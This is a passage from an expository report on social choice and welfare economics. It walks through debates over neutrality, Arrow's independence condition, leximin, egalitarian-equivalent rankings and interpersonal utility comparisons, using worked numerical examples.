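Samuelson replied to Kemp and Ng in 1977 with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose Ann has all 100 and it would be better to give one to Ben. Ann prefers (100, 0) and Ben prefers (99, 1), so society's preference matches Ben's. Under neutrality, it must then match Ben's whenever he and Ann disagree, so society must prefer (0, 100) to both (100, 0) and (50, 50). Neutrality therefore requires anyone who approves of giving Ben one chocolate to approve of giving him all 100. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote Samuelson's comment that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

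The argument relies only on neutrality, not on the Pareto criterion, transitivity, or preferences that nobody actually has. A transfer of one chocolate and a transfer of 100 have the same pattern of winners and losers. A neutral rule depends only on that pattern, so it must treat the two transfers alike.

Neutrality also prevents a rule from helping whichever person is worse off. If giving Ben one of Ann's chocolates is an improvement when she has all 100, then giving Ann one of Ben's should be an improvement when he has them all. A neutral rule cannot make both judgements, because the first puts Ben's preference above Ann's and the second does the reverse.

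David Mayston had published a similar example in 1974. The first person is starving in one state and the second in another. In a third state both are well fed, but each has £1 less than when the other is starving. An observer may think it right for the first person to give up £1 so that the second does not starve. Under neutrality, the observer must then think it right for the first person to starve so that the second can have an extra £1.

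Feldman and Serrano find the chocolates example vivid but not a compelling reason to give up neutrality. One of their replies is that society could treat (100, 0) and (99, 1) as equally good, in which case all 101 divisions of the chocolates would tie. This is consistent, but it requires giving up the judgement that (50, 50) is better than (100, 0). It also works only if nobody can throw chocolates away. If people can, the argument from the diagram applies, and a neutral rule that satisfies the Pareto criterion must either have a dictator or, like the Pareto extension rule, give up transitive ties.

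Their other reply is that majority voting is neutral, as is any procedure that counts the people for and against each option without weighing how strongly they feel. Neutrality seems reasonable in an election, where nobody wants the rules to favour one candidate, but it can be too strong even in politics. Pollak observed that if a group of jurors can elect a foreman over the objections of the rest, neutrality implies that the same group can convict the defendant over the objections of the rest.

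### How independence leads to neutrality

Samuelson did not extend his attack to Arrow's theorem, which he regarded as a contribution to the theory of voting. He called Arrow's conditions plausible for voting but dismissed Kemp and Ng's neutrality condition as "gratuitous". Fleurbaey and Mongin consider this inconsistent, because independence leads to neutrality when a rule has to cover every profile. The only other assumption needed is that society treats two states as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them.

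Suppose there are four states x, y, z and w, and Ann prefers x to y and z to w, while Ben has the opposite preferences. In a profile where everyone is also indifferent between x and z, and between y and w, society must treat x and z as equally good, and likewise y and w. It must therefore rank x against y in the same way as z against w. By independence, the two rankings must also match in every other profile where people have the same preferences over these two pairs.

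The lemma in Weymark's proof, under which a group that gets its way on one pair gets its way on all of them, is a version of the same idea. Sen therefore saw little difference between the two kinds of theorem, and thought that anyone who objects to neutrality should also object to Arrow's theorem. The chocolates example supports this view, because if neutrality is unacceptable for dividing chocolates, so is any set of conditions that implies it.

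### When there is only one good

The derivation above requires more than one preference profile, so it fails when selfish people divide a single good, a case Arrow noticed. In that case, a social ranking can take distribution into account.

One such ranking is *leximin*, applied to people's shares. It ranks divisions by their smallest share, with larger being better. If the smallest shares are equal, it compares the next smallest, and so on. Leximin ranks (50, 50) above (49, 51), which it ranks above (1, 99), and it treats (1, 99) and (99, 1) as equally good. It can compare any two divisions, and its rankings are transitive. It also satisfies the strong Pareto criterion, because if one person gets more and nobody gets less, at least one number in the sorted list of shares rises and none falls.

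Neutrality is the only condition in the single-profile theorem that leximin violates. Ann prefers (60, 40) to (50, 50) and (50, 50) to (1, 99), while Ben has the opposite preference in both cases. Leximin's ranking matches Ben's preference in the first case and Ann's in the second, but a neutral rule has to match the same person's preference in both.

Leximin has drawbacks too. It prefers (50, 50) to (49, 500) because it gives absolute priority to the smallest share. Another possible rule adds up the square roots of people's shares, as in the earlier utilitarian example. It prefers (49, 500), which scores 29.4, to (50, 50), which scores 14.1. Here the square root reflects a judgement about how much weight to give extra units, rather than a measurement of how much anyone enjoys them.

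Samuelson tended to use examples with one good, which weakened his later case against independence. In 1987 he considered two people dividing apples. He supposed that they had the same utility function and that social welfare was a weighted sum of their utilities. If (10, 5) and (5, 10) are equally good, the two weights must be equal, so (15, 5) and (5, 15) are equally good too. He concluded that a judgement about one pair of divisions can reasonably depend on a judgement about another. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that the example cannot count against independence, because the condition holds automatically when there is only one good. An ordinal theory also cannot give any meaning to the claim that two people have the same utility function.

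With several goods, someone has to decide how one person's bundle compares with another's. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that a Bergson–Samuelson function can do this without comparing utilities. The method is based on egalitarian-equivalence, which relies on people's indifference curves.

### Comparing utilities or accepting a dictator

Parks concluded from his theorem that a Bergson–Samuelson function "must make interpersonal comparisons or be dictatorial", and Kemp and Ng took much the same view. Samuelson denied that economists had to choose between the two. Leximin proves him right in the case of one good, since it compares chocolates rather than utilities and has no dictator.

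Fleurbaey and Mongin trace Parks's conclusion to a mistake about W, the function that combines people's utilities. Suppose Ann's and Ben's utilities equal their units, and W equals the lower of the two. W is then 30 for (60, 30) and 50 for (50, 50), so (50, 50) is better. Ordinal information does not fix the scale, so we could also multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten. If W stays the same, it is now 60 for (60, 30) and 50 for (50, 50), and the ranking has reversed. Parks required the same W to give the same rankings after every such change of scale, and only a dictatorial W can do this.

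But Samuelson had explained in 1947 that W should change along with the utility scales. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, the new W divides them by ten before taking the lower one, so the ranking of divisions doesn't change. Arrow accepted this in 1983 and agreed that non-dictatorial Bergson–Samuelson functions exist, although he had claimed in his book that economists could not construct one.

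Kemp and Ng changed their argument during the dispute. In 1976 they presented neutrality as one of several reasonable conditions. After the chocolates example, they said they were claiming only that neutrality expressed the requirement that "only individual orderings count", not that it was reasonable. Their 1982 proof of this claim assumed independence, which they defended by calling it extremely reasonable.

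Mayston showed why respect for people's orderings does not require neutrality. His example uses the divisions (4, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4) and (1, 3), with Ann's share first. Suppose an observer judges (4, 2) and (1, 3) to be equally good. Both people prefer (2, 4) to (1, 3) and (4, 2) to (3, 1). By the Pareto criterion and transitivity, (2, 4) must then be better than (3, 1).

A neutral rule would also have to treat (3, 1) and (2, 4) as equally good, since in both pairs Ann prefers the first division and Ben the second. Yet their orderings distinguish the two pairs. In Ann's ordering, (3, 1) and (2, 4) both lie between (4, 2) and (1, 3), so she has less at stake in choosing between (3, 1) and (2, 4) than in choosing between (4, 2) and (1, 3). In Ben's ordering, (4, 2) and (1, 3) lie between (3, 1) and (2, 4), so he has more at stake in choosing between (3, 1) and (2, 4). The orderings therefore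 give some information about the relative size of gains and losses without any cardinal measure of utility. There may be ethical reasons to ignore this information, but as Fleurbaey and Mongin argue, those reasons do not follow from using only ordinal preferences.

Sen partly defended Kemp and Ng. He read Samuelson's formula as applying one fixed W to people's utility numbers, and the impossibility does follow from that reading. By 1986 he had acknowledged that Samuelson had apparently never meant to insist on neutrality.

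Fleurbaey and Mongin agree with Samuelson's conclusion but criticize his argument for it. He kept returning to the number of profiles, and he sketched an example of a suitable function without showing that it violated neutrality. He and Bergson had also written repeatedly that a complete social ranking requires interpersonal comparisons, and in 1947 Samuelson referred explicitly to comparisons of utility. Fleurbaey and Mongin think the two often meant comparisons of wealth, economic position or indifference curves.

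Many economists nevertheless thought Arrow's theorem refuted Bergson. According to the memoir *Abram Bergson*, this confusion may help explain why he never won a Nobel prize. In *The Death of Welfare Economics*, Igersheim (2019) describes a controversy between Arrow and Samuelson that lasted more than fifty years and is almost unknown among scholars. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) argues that logical positivism led Arrow to impose independence on every ethical method of combining preferences, and calls this "an unfortunate idea".

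Samuelson showed that a ranking can take distribution into account without comparing utilities, but not which ranking to use. His framework allows leximin and the sum of square roots, but also a ranking that puts (0, 100) first, since he wrote in 1947 that "any possible opinion is admissible". Leximin also compares people's shares, and someone has to decide that shares are the right thing to compare. If Ben is ill and needs twice as many units as Ann to live equally well, an equal division may not be fair to him, and neither person's ordering of the divisions would show this.

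## Rankings built from indifference curves

Leximin satisfies the Pareto criterion when people divide a single good. When there are several goods, equal shares can conflict with the Pareto criterion. If Ann prefers bread and Ben prefers wine, and each has half of both, they can both gain by trading some of Ann's wine for some of Ben's bread, so equal division is not Pareto-optimal.

Dividing every good equally and then letting people trade is an obvious repair, but *Beyond Pareto Optimality* (Ng 1982) shows that it still conflicts with the weak Pareto criterion. In Ng's example, there is only one good to divide, but the weather also varies.

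### Petrol and the weather

Jan and Kelvin share ten units of petrol, and each wants as much as possible whatever the weather. Jan prefers hot weather if she has seven units, enough to go swimming. Otherwise she prefers cold weather, even with less petrol. Kelvin prefers cold weather if he has seven units, enough to go skiing. Otherwise he prefers hot weather, even with less petrol.

| State | Weather | Jan's petrol | Kelvin's petrol |
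|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hot | 7 | 3 |
| H2 | Hot | 5 | 5 |
| C1 | Cold | 3 | 7 |
| C2 | Cold | 5 | 5 |

H1 and H2 differ only in how Jan and Kelvin divide the petrol, so anyone who favours equal shares ranks H2 above H1. For the same reason they rank C2 above C1.

Both people prefer C1 to H2, because Jan would rather have three units in the cold than five in the heat without swimming, and Kelvin can ski in C1. Both also prefer H1 to C2, because Jan can swim in H1, and Kelvin would rather have three units in the heat than five in snow he can't ski on.

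These judgements form a cycle in which H2 is better than H1, C1 is better than H2, C2 is better than C1, and H1 is better than C2. A society that starts at H1 and accepts each improvement moves to H2, then C1, then C2, where both people are worse off than they were at H1.

Ng argues that Jan and Kelvin may be unable to avoid this by agreeing in advance to stay away from H2 and C2, because negotiating may cost too much and only one kind of weather may ever be possible. The second reason is also why they cannot even out their petrol over the seasons.

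### Transfers from richer to poorer

Full equality may be too strong a requirement. Under the weaker Pigou-Dalton principle, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if the giver does not end up the poorer of the two. With one good, leximin and the sum of square roots both satisfy this principle and the Pareto criterion.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, extend the transfer principle cautiously to several goods. Ann counts as richer than Ben only if she has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. After the transfer, she must still have at least as much of every good as he does. They prove that if at least two people have different preferences, no transitive ranking satisfies both this principle and the weak Pareto criterion, even if it leaves some pairs unranked.

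A bundle (x, y) contains x units of bread and y units of wine. Ann likes to have the two in balance and ranks bundles by √(xy). Ben cares only about the total and ranks them by (x + y)/2. The formulas record only each person's ordering, so we cannot tell who is happier by comparing Ann's numbers with Ben's.

| Allocation | Ann's bundle | Ben's bundle | Ann's √(xy) | Ben's (x + y)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
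| W | (8, 8) | (12, 12) | 8 | 12 |
| X | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Y | (21, 5) | (20, 1) | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Z | (21, 3) | (20, 3) | 7.9 | 11.5 |

In W, Ben has more of both goods, and giving Ann two units of each produces X. In Y, Ann has more of both goods, and giving Ben two units of wine produces Z. The transfer principle therefore makes X at least as good as W, and Z at least as good as Y. But both people prefer W to Z and Y to X, which creates another cycle.

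The cycle remains even if we give one principle priority. If we apply the Pareto criterion first and use the transfer principle only for conflict pairs, all four judgements still hold, because W against X and Y against Z are conflict pairs. They also hold if we apply the transfer principle first. Fleurbaey and Trannoy add that the conflict can arise even among allocations that are very close together.

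These four allocations do not all use the same total amounts of bread and wine. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the conflict disappears if the totals are fixed and there are only two people. Suppose Ann makes a transfer to Ben that qualifies under the principle. She must have at least half of every good before and after the transfer. Any later Pareto improvement leaves her at least as well off, so Ben never becomes the richer of the two. All qualifying transfers therefore go to Ben. No step makes him worse off, so the steps cannot form a cycle.

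With three or more people, the conflict returns even when the totals are fixed. Transfers to or from the third person change the amounts the other two hold between them. In Fleurbaey and Trannoy's example, the first two people together hold 23 per cent of one good and 63 per cent of the other in some allocations, and 46 and 26 per cent in others.

There is no conflict if everyone has the same preferences. Comparing quantities of goods can also make sense when nobody knows people's preferences, or when there are ethical reasons to ignore them. Fleurbaey and Trannoy give the example of the black market in kidneys, which provides some information about how much money poor people would accept for a kidney. They doubt we would want to use this information to judge welfare.

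### Fair allocation

Economists who study fair allocation look for standards of equity that use people's preferences without comparing their welfare. The best known is *no-envy*, which Duncan Foley proposed in 1967. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. When people exchange a fixed stock of goods, trading in a competitive market from an equal division leads to an allocation that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal. Such an allocation may not exist when people also produce goods.

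No-envy only sorts allocations into those that pass and those that fail, so it cannot rank options that all fail. Fleurbaey and Trannoy point out that ranking allocations by an envy-based version of the transfer principle again conflicts with the Pareto criterion.

Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler suggested a different standard in 1978. An allocation is *egalitarian-equivalent* if there is a single bundle that every person finds exactly as good as their own. Each person is then as well off, in their own judgment, as if everyone had that bundle. In his 1979 paper, Pazner suggested turning this idea into a ranking that also covers unequal allocations.

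The ranking uses *indifference curves*. A person's indifference curve through a bundle contains all the bundles they find exactly as good as that one. We choose a reference bundle, such as the *endowment* (the total amount of every good available). For each person, we find the fraction of the reference bundle that they consider as good as their own bundle. We then rank allocations by the lowest of these fractions, with higher being better.

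Suppose that Ann and Ben have the preferences above and an endowment of ten units of bread and ten of wine.

| Allocation | Ann's bundle | Ben's bundle | Ann's fraction | Ben's fraction | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 9) | (6, 1) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Q | (4, 4) | (6, 6) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| R | (1, 1) | (9, 9) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In P, Ann has (4, 9). Since √(4 × 9) = 6, she would be equally satisfied with (6, 6), which is 0.6 of the endowment. Ben has (6, 1), which he finds as good as (3.5, 3.5), or 0.35 of the endowment.

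The ranking by lowest fraction places Q above P and P above R. Moving from P to either Q or R makes Ann worse off and Ben better off, but Ann loses a moderate amount in Q and is left with very little in R. The Pareto criterion doesn't rank P against Q or R, and a neutral rule would have to treat both moves alike. All three allocations also fail the no-envy test, since Ben envies Ann in P and Ann envies Ben in Q and R.

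This does not require comparing Ann's welfare with Ben's. If we multiplied all of Ben's utility numbers by ten, he would still find (6, 1) exactly as good as (3.5, 3.5). The man in Robbins's example, who insists that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from any income, would get the same fraction whether or not he was right. The ranking compares bundles instead. By its standard, Ben is worse off than Ann in P because (3.5, 3.5) is less than (6, 6).

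The ranking satisfies the weak Pareto criterion because when everyone gets a bundle they prefer, every fraction rises, including the lowest. It violates the strong criterion because giving Ben more in Q leaves the lowest fraction at 0.4. Applying leximin to the fractions produces a ranking that satisfies both criteria.

The method also does not require absolute priority for the person with the lowest fraction. Adding up the square roots of the fractions gives about 1.41 for Q, 1.37 for P and 1.26 for R, so the order is the same. Mayston described a large family of such sums in 1974, but as Fleurbaey and Mongin note, he did not explain how a society should choose among them.

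With the preferences above, the best allocation gives each person (5, 5), but it need not divide goods equally. Suppose Ben comes to value bread twice as much as wine and ranks bundles by (2x + y)/3. The best allocation then gives Ann about (3.6, 7.3) and Ben about (6.4, 2.7). Each finds their own bundle as good as 51 per cent of the endowment, so both prefer this allocation to an equal split.

This method avoids the cycle among W, X, Y and Z by giving up part of the transfer principle. Measured in bundles with equal amounts of bread and wine, the lowest values are 10.2 for Y, 10 for X, 8 for W and 7.9 for Z. Ben's transfer to Ann in W therefore counts as an improvement, but Ann's transfer to Ben in Y does not. In Y, Ann has more bread and more wine than Ben, yet she counts as slightly worse off because she does not much value bread without wine. Some people will find that hard to accept,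 but Fleurbaey and Trannoy's theorem shows that a ranking that always favors the person who has less of everything must sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less.

### What the ranking needs to know

The ranking also violates independence. Suppose Ben comes to care much more about bread than wine and ranks bundles by (9x + y)/10. He still prefers his bundle in Q, (6, 6), to his bundle in P, (6, 1), and Ann's preferences have not changed, so independence requires P and Q to stay in the same order. But Ben now finds (6, 1) as good as (5.5, 5.5). The lowest fraction in P therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.55 while the lowest in Q remains 0.4, so P now ranks above Q.

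This seems reasonable, because moving from P to Q takes five units of wine from Ann, to whom they matter, and gives five units to Ben, to whom they now hardly matter. A rule can reflect this only if it uses information about how Ben ranks bundles that appear in neither allocation, such as (5.5, 5.5).

In *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002) ask how much of this extra information a rule needs. They start from Arrow's independence condition and relax it in stages. They assume that people are selfish and want more of every good, and they require a social ordering that satisfies the weak Pareto criterion. Anonymity here means that if Ann and Ben swap both their preferences and their bundles, the social ranking stays the same. Their definition of a dictator ignores allocations that leave someone with nothing.

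| Information about each person, besides their preference between the two allocations | Result |
|---|---|
| None | There must be a dictator |
| The slopes of their indifference curves at their two bundles | There must be a dictator |
| The parts of the curves that lie within the total amounts of goods used | There must be a dictator |
| The parts of the curves within some fixed distance of their bundles | A rule can avoid a dictator but cannot satisfy anonymity |
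| The points where the curves cross a fixed line through the origin | A rule can satisfy anonymity |
| The whole curves | A rule can satisfy anonymity |

The slope of an indifference curve is the rate at which a person would trade a little of one good for another. Economists often use these slopes to test whether an allocation is efficient, so it is natural to add them to the information used for a social ranking, but the ranking still has a dictator.

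A rule that uses only the parts of the indifference curves within a fixed distance of each bundle can avoid dictatorship, but only in a rather odd way. In the example Fleurbaey and colleagues use to prove that it can, Ann decides unless both allocations leave her with almost nothing, in which case Ben decides. Neither is a dictator, but the rule is hardly fair to Ben. No rule of this kind can satisfy anonymity, however large the fixed distance is, even if it can also use the parts of the curves that lie within some fixed multiple of the available totals.

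The total amounts of goods matter little to the ranking, which may seem surprising. In the example with P, Q and R, all the equivalent bundles lie within the endowment of (10, 10), but equivalent bundles can also exceed what is available. In Y, Ann and Ben have 41 units of bread and six of wine between them. Ann finds her bundle as good as about (10.2, 10.2), which contains more wine than there is. Ranking Y therefore requires knowing how Ann compares her bundle with one that nobody could have.

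The lowest-fraction ranking needs only the point where each relevant indifference curve crosses the line from zero through the reference bundle. Fleurbaey and colleagues use this ranking to prove that such information is enough for anonymity. The ranking therefore doesn't require much information about people's preferences, but some of it may concern bundles far from the ones they have.

A ranking that violates Arrow's independence condition can still satisfy a weaker one. Pazner proposed that the ranking of two allocations should depend only on people's indifference curves through their bundles in those allocations. The lowest-fraction ranking satisfies this condition, so changes in preferences that leave those curves the same don't affect how it ranks the two allocations.

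### Choosing the reference bundle

Critics can object that the reference bundle is arbitrary, but sometimes the choice makes little difference. With Ann's and Ben's original preferences, Q ranks above P for any reference mixture of bread and wine, and P ranks above R unless the reference contains at least 47 times as much of one good as of the other.

In the petrol example, however, the choice decides which state comes first. We could measure each person's position by the amount of petrol in hot weather that would be as good for them as their actual state. Jan is then at 7 in H1, at 5 in H2, and between 5 and 7 in C1 and C2. Kelvin is at 3 in H1, at 5 in H2, above 5 in C1 and below 3 in C2. If we rank the states by the lower of the two numbers, the order is C1, H2, H1, C2. If we measure by petrol in cold weather instead, the order is H1, C2, C1, H2.

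Both orders respect the Pareto criterion and neither contains a cycle. But the first matches Kelvin's own ranking of the four states and the second matches Jan's, so choosing between the two references is in effect choosing between Jan and Kelvin.

Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that the reference bundle "need not be arbitrary", since it could reflect a view about fairness or be the total resources available. Using the total resources fits Arrow's opinion that wine-lovers should not get extra bread when all the wine is destroyed. If the reference bundle still contains wine, someone who loves wine and has only bread is likely to have a low fraction, and the ranking will tend to favour giving them more bread. If it contains only the remaining bread, the ranking favours equal shares of bread.

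But the reference cannot always change with the resources available. Suppose we compare W with X using their total, (20, 20), and Y with Z using theirs, (41, 6). X then ranks above W because its lowest fraction is 0.5 and W's is 0.4. Z ranks above Y because its lowest fraction is 0.49 and Y's is 0.45. Both people still prefer W to Z and Y to X, so the rankings form a cycle again.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove a similar result for any ranking meant to select, for every possible total of goods, the Pareto-optimal allocations in which nobody has less of everything than someone else. No such ranking can satisfy the weak Pareto criterion, but one can if the totals always contain the goods in the same proportions. They therefore regard a fixed reference as one of the concessions needed to respect the Pareto criterion.

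Choosing a reference bundle is thus a value judgement, like choosing between leximin and a sum of square roots. There are reasons for and against particular choices, but people's orderings do not determine which one to make.

### Are cardinal comparisons unavoidable?

Ng lists egalitarian-equivalence among several standards of fairness that he says violate the weak Pareto criterion. He argues that each standard favours equal petrol whether the weather is hot or cold, which produces the cycle. This is true if we apply egalitarian-equivalence separately to each kind of weather, but not if the ranking uses a fixed reference. If the reference is petrol in hot weather, C1 ranks above C2, although C2 divides the petrol equally.

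Ng also makes a more general argument, Proposition 4, about rules that rank two states using only each person's ranking of them and some but not all of the facts about the states. Such a rule might follow the majority and break ties in favour of more equal incomes. He claims that if people's preferences are varied enough, no such rule can satisfy anonymity and the Pareto criterion and still give a consistent ordering. He concludes that where people disagree, we need to compare the sizes of their gains and losses.

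The proof generalizes the petrol example. It starts with a move between two states that Jan and Kelvin rank differently, and supposes that the rule favours Kelvin. It then uses a state that both prefer to the one the rule chose, and a second move from there, of the same kind as the first, that favours Jan. Because the rule does not use all the facts, it can treat the two moves alike even though they differ in how much each person gains or loses. If Jan loses more in the first move than she gains in the second, and Kelvin gains less in the first than he loses in the second, both can end up worse off than when they started.

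Ng acknowledges that the argument does not exclude an ordering that uses people's preferences and a complete description of each state, but he thinks that this "is hardly a rule". The lowest-fraction ranking is a counterexample, because it uses every person's full bundle but applies one short formula to any allocation and any preferences.

Another reason it falls outside Proposition 4 is that it uses people's preferences about bundles that appear in neither state. Ng's definition excludes this information, and he accepts in a footnote that the definition therefore contains an element of independence. He considers this compelling, arguing that each social state already includes every relevant detail. In 1987 he and Kemp went further and wrote that "to understand independence is to accept it".

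Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that even when each state is fully described, people's preferences between the two states are not all that matters. We could add to the description of P that Ben finds his bundle as good as 0.35 of the endowment. The description would then contain everything the ranking needs. But Ben would still prefer Q to P, and independence would still prevent a rule from using any other fact about his preferences.

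In Ng's most persuasive argument, a hospital's rule of treating bee stings before ant bites may be sensible, but only because bee stings usually hurt more. If one patient suffers terribly from ant bites, we would want to make an exception, and Ng says we would then be comparing that patient's suffering with other people's.

People's orderings can sometimes reveal such differences. Suppose Ben is ill, and any number of units is as good for him as half that number would be if he were healthy. Ann is healthy, and they have 100 units to divide. If we measure each person's position by the number of units that would be equally good for them in good health, an equal split puts Ann at 50 and Ben at 25. The best division gives Ben about 67 units and Ann about 33, which puts both at about 33.

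This works because the illness affects a trade-off that Ben can report. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben rank all combinations of bundles and states of health in the same way, but Ben is miserable and gets much less out of every one of them. If they had equal bundles and equal health, they would have equal fractions, and their indifference curves would not show the difference.

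## Rankings built from comparisons between people

A rule must compare Ben's welfare with Ann's to account for misery that his ordering does not show. In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow such comparisons. His rules start from a utility function for each person, instead of an ordering, and an assumption about what the utility numbers mean.

### What a utility number can mean

The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale used. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is larger than a rise from 20 to 25 on either scale, so that comparison is meaningful.

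Economists likewise specify which changes of scale preserve the information in utility numbers, and then require the social ranking to stay the same after any such change. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) sets out the main possibilities.

| Assumption | Permitted changes to the numbers | What a rule can use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison between people | A separate increasing function for each person | Which of two states a person prefers |
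| Cardinal, no comparison between people | A separate multiplier and a separate added constant for each person | The relative sizes of a person's own gains and losses |
| Comparable levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Who is worse off than whom |
| Comparable units | The same multiplier for everyone, but separate added constants | Whether Ann's loss is larger than Ben's gain |
| Full comparability | The same multiplier and the same added constant for everyone | Both levels and differences |

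The results below also assume that the ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those states. This follows if the rule works for all possible utility functions, satisfies a version of independence for utilities, and treats two states as equally good when each person has the same utility in both. Robert Goodin defended the last condition by arguing that if one state is better than another, it should be better for at least one person. Otherwise a supposed improvement might help nobody.

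The assumption excludes some things that many people care about. A rule that uses only utilities cannot take into account that Ann worked for her share and Ben did not.

### Strength of preference without comparisons

Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal utilities do not avoid Arrow's theorem if people's scales are not comparable. Blackorby and Bossert give a short general proof. A rule that ranks two states uses only two numbers for each person, their utilities in those states. Because a straight line can pass through any two points, multiplying by one constant and adding another can change those numbers in the same way as any given increasing function. If such rescaling never affects the rule's ranking, then no increasing function affects it either, so the rule can use only ordinal information.

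One solution is to let the rule use a third state as a benchmark. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, describe a version of John Nash's bargaining solution in which the benchmark is fixed, such as what happens if a service fails. The rule multiplies together everyone's gains over the benchmark. Suppose utility equals units and Ann and Ben would get nothing at the benchmark. The product is 2,500 for (50, 50), 2,499 for (49, 51) and 99 for (1, 99). If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, all three products increase tenfold and the ranking does not change.

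This rule distinguishes the small shift from the large one without comparing Ann's utility with Ben's. But the benchmark affects who gets what. If Ben would have 40 units at the benchmark and Ann none, the best division is (30, 70).

### Comparing levels and comparing differences

The numbers in this example come from a dialogue that Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) uses to argue about utilitarianism. Ann's utility is 10 in state x and 5 in state y, while Ben's is 0 in x and 2 in y. The utilitarian sum favours x, by 10 to 7. Leximin, now applied to utilities instead of shares, favours y, because Ben is worse off than Ann in both states and has more utility in y.

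The two rules need different information, as we can see by changing the numbers.

| Change | Ann and Ben in x | Ann and Ben in y | Sum favours | Leximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0 | 5, 2 | x | y |
| Take the square root of every number | 3.2, 0 | 2.2, 1.4 | y | y |
| Add ten to Ben's numbers | 10, 10 | 5, 12 | x | x |

Taking the square root of everyone's welfare numbers does not change who is worse off than whom, so it should not change the ranking if we can compare only levels. This rules out the sum, but we can still use leximin. Adding ten to all of Ben's numbers does not change the size of anyone's gain or loss. If we can compare only differences, the ranking should therefore stay the same, which it does under the sum but may not under leximin.

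Comparing only differences in utility between people leads to ranking states by total utility. Suppose Ann and Ben have utilities of 10 and 0 in one state and 5 and 5 in another. Since only differences matter, we can subtract 5 from Ann's utility in both states, which leaves 5 and 0 in the first and 0 and 5 in the second. By anonymity these are equally good, so the original states are equally good. The same argument applies to any two states with the same total, and the strong Pareto criterion then ranks larger totals above smaller ones.

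Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the general result in 1977. The argument also shows why ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities ignores how people share a given total, because a rule that cannot identify who is worse off provides no basis for ranking 5 and 5 above 10 and 0.

If we can compare only people's levels of utility, a rule that satisfies anonymity, the weak Pareto criterion and *continuity* (small changes in utility can't make the ranking jump) must always follow the utility of whoever holds a particular position, which could be the worst-off person or the best-off.

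Theorists derive leximin by dropping continuity and adding other conditions. For two people, Sen uses an equity condition under which, if their interests conflict and one of them is worse off in both states, the state that is better for that person must be at least as good overall. Ben is worse off than Ann in both x and y, and he does better in y, so y must be at least as good as x. Sen points out that if we can compare only levels, it is meaningless to object that Ann loses 5 so that Ben can gain 2, because we cannot compare her loss with his gain.

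D'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin for three or more people using *separability*, the requirement that people whose utility does not change have no effect on the ranking. Leximin lets the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweigh huge losses for any number of better-off people. Sen considers the step from two people to many the least acceptable part of leximin.

Under full comparability, we can compare both levels and differences of welfare between people. Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that, even then, with at least three people, anonymity, the strong Pareto criterion, separability and a mild preference for equality allow only leximin or ranking states by the sum of welfare, possibly favouring equality when sums are the same. Adding continuity leaves only the plain sum.

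Dropping separability allows compromises, such as ranking states by a weighted average of mean utility and the lowest utility. In the example above, this rule favours y if the lowest utility has a weight of more than three-sevenths. But if that weight is one half, adding a third person with a utility of −1 in both states makes the rule favour x, even though the choice between x and y does not affect that person.

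Adding up the square roots of people's utilities is another compromise, but it requires zero to have a fixed meaning. This sum is 3.7 for y and 3.2 for x. If we add ten to everyone's utility, it becomes 7.3 for y and 7.6 for x, and the ranking reverses.

### When one person gets less out of everything

The two rules disagree most sharply when people differ in how much they benefit from the same resources. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone who is easy to please. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her units and Ben's is half the square root of his.

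| Division of 100 units | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Total | Best according to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 20) | 8.9 | 2.2 | 11.2 | The sum |
| (50, 50) | 7.1 | 3.5 | 10.6 | Neither |
| (20, 80) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | Leximin |

Maximising the sum leaves Ben doubly worse off, since he gets less out of each unit and also receives fewer. Sen does not claim that this happens to everyone with low utility. If Ben were five points less happy than Ann at every level of income, an extra unit would be worth as much to him as to her, and an equal division would maximise the sum.

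Leximin can also be hard to accept. Suppose three people have the same utility function and incomes of 90, 6 and 4. The richest gives 40 to the middle person, and the poorest gives 1 to the middle person, leaving 50, 47 and 3. Leximin ranks the new distribution lower because the poorest person has less, even though the gap between the other two almost disappears. Sen (1974) argues in *Rawls versus Bentham* that a rule should allow some trade-offs of this kind. He concludes that utilitarianism ignores levels of welfare and leximin ignores differences in welfare, while people who judge distributions usually care about both.

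In practice, the choice of ranking may depend on what we can find out. Hall and colleagues consider an electricity grid that cannot take all the power that households generate. If a lost unit of power harms each household equally, the operator can add up the losses and minimize the total. If the operator can tell only who loses most, it can minimize the largest loss. If it doesn't know how much the losses harm each household, it can use the Nash product. According to *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), full comparability is hard to justify for households without a detailed estimate of what energy is worth to each customer.

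### Partial comparability

So far, this report has treated two people's units of utility as either comparable or not. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observes that many ordinary judgements lie in between. In his best-known example, we can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without an exact exchange rate between his utility and theirs.

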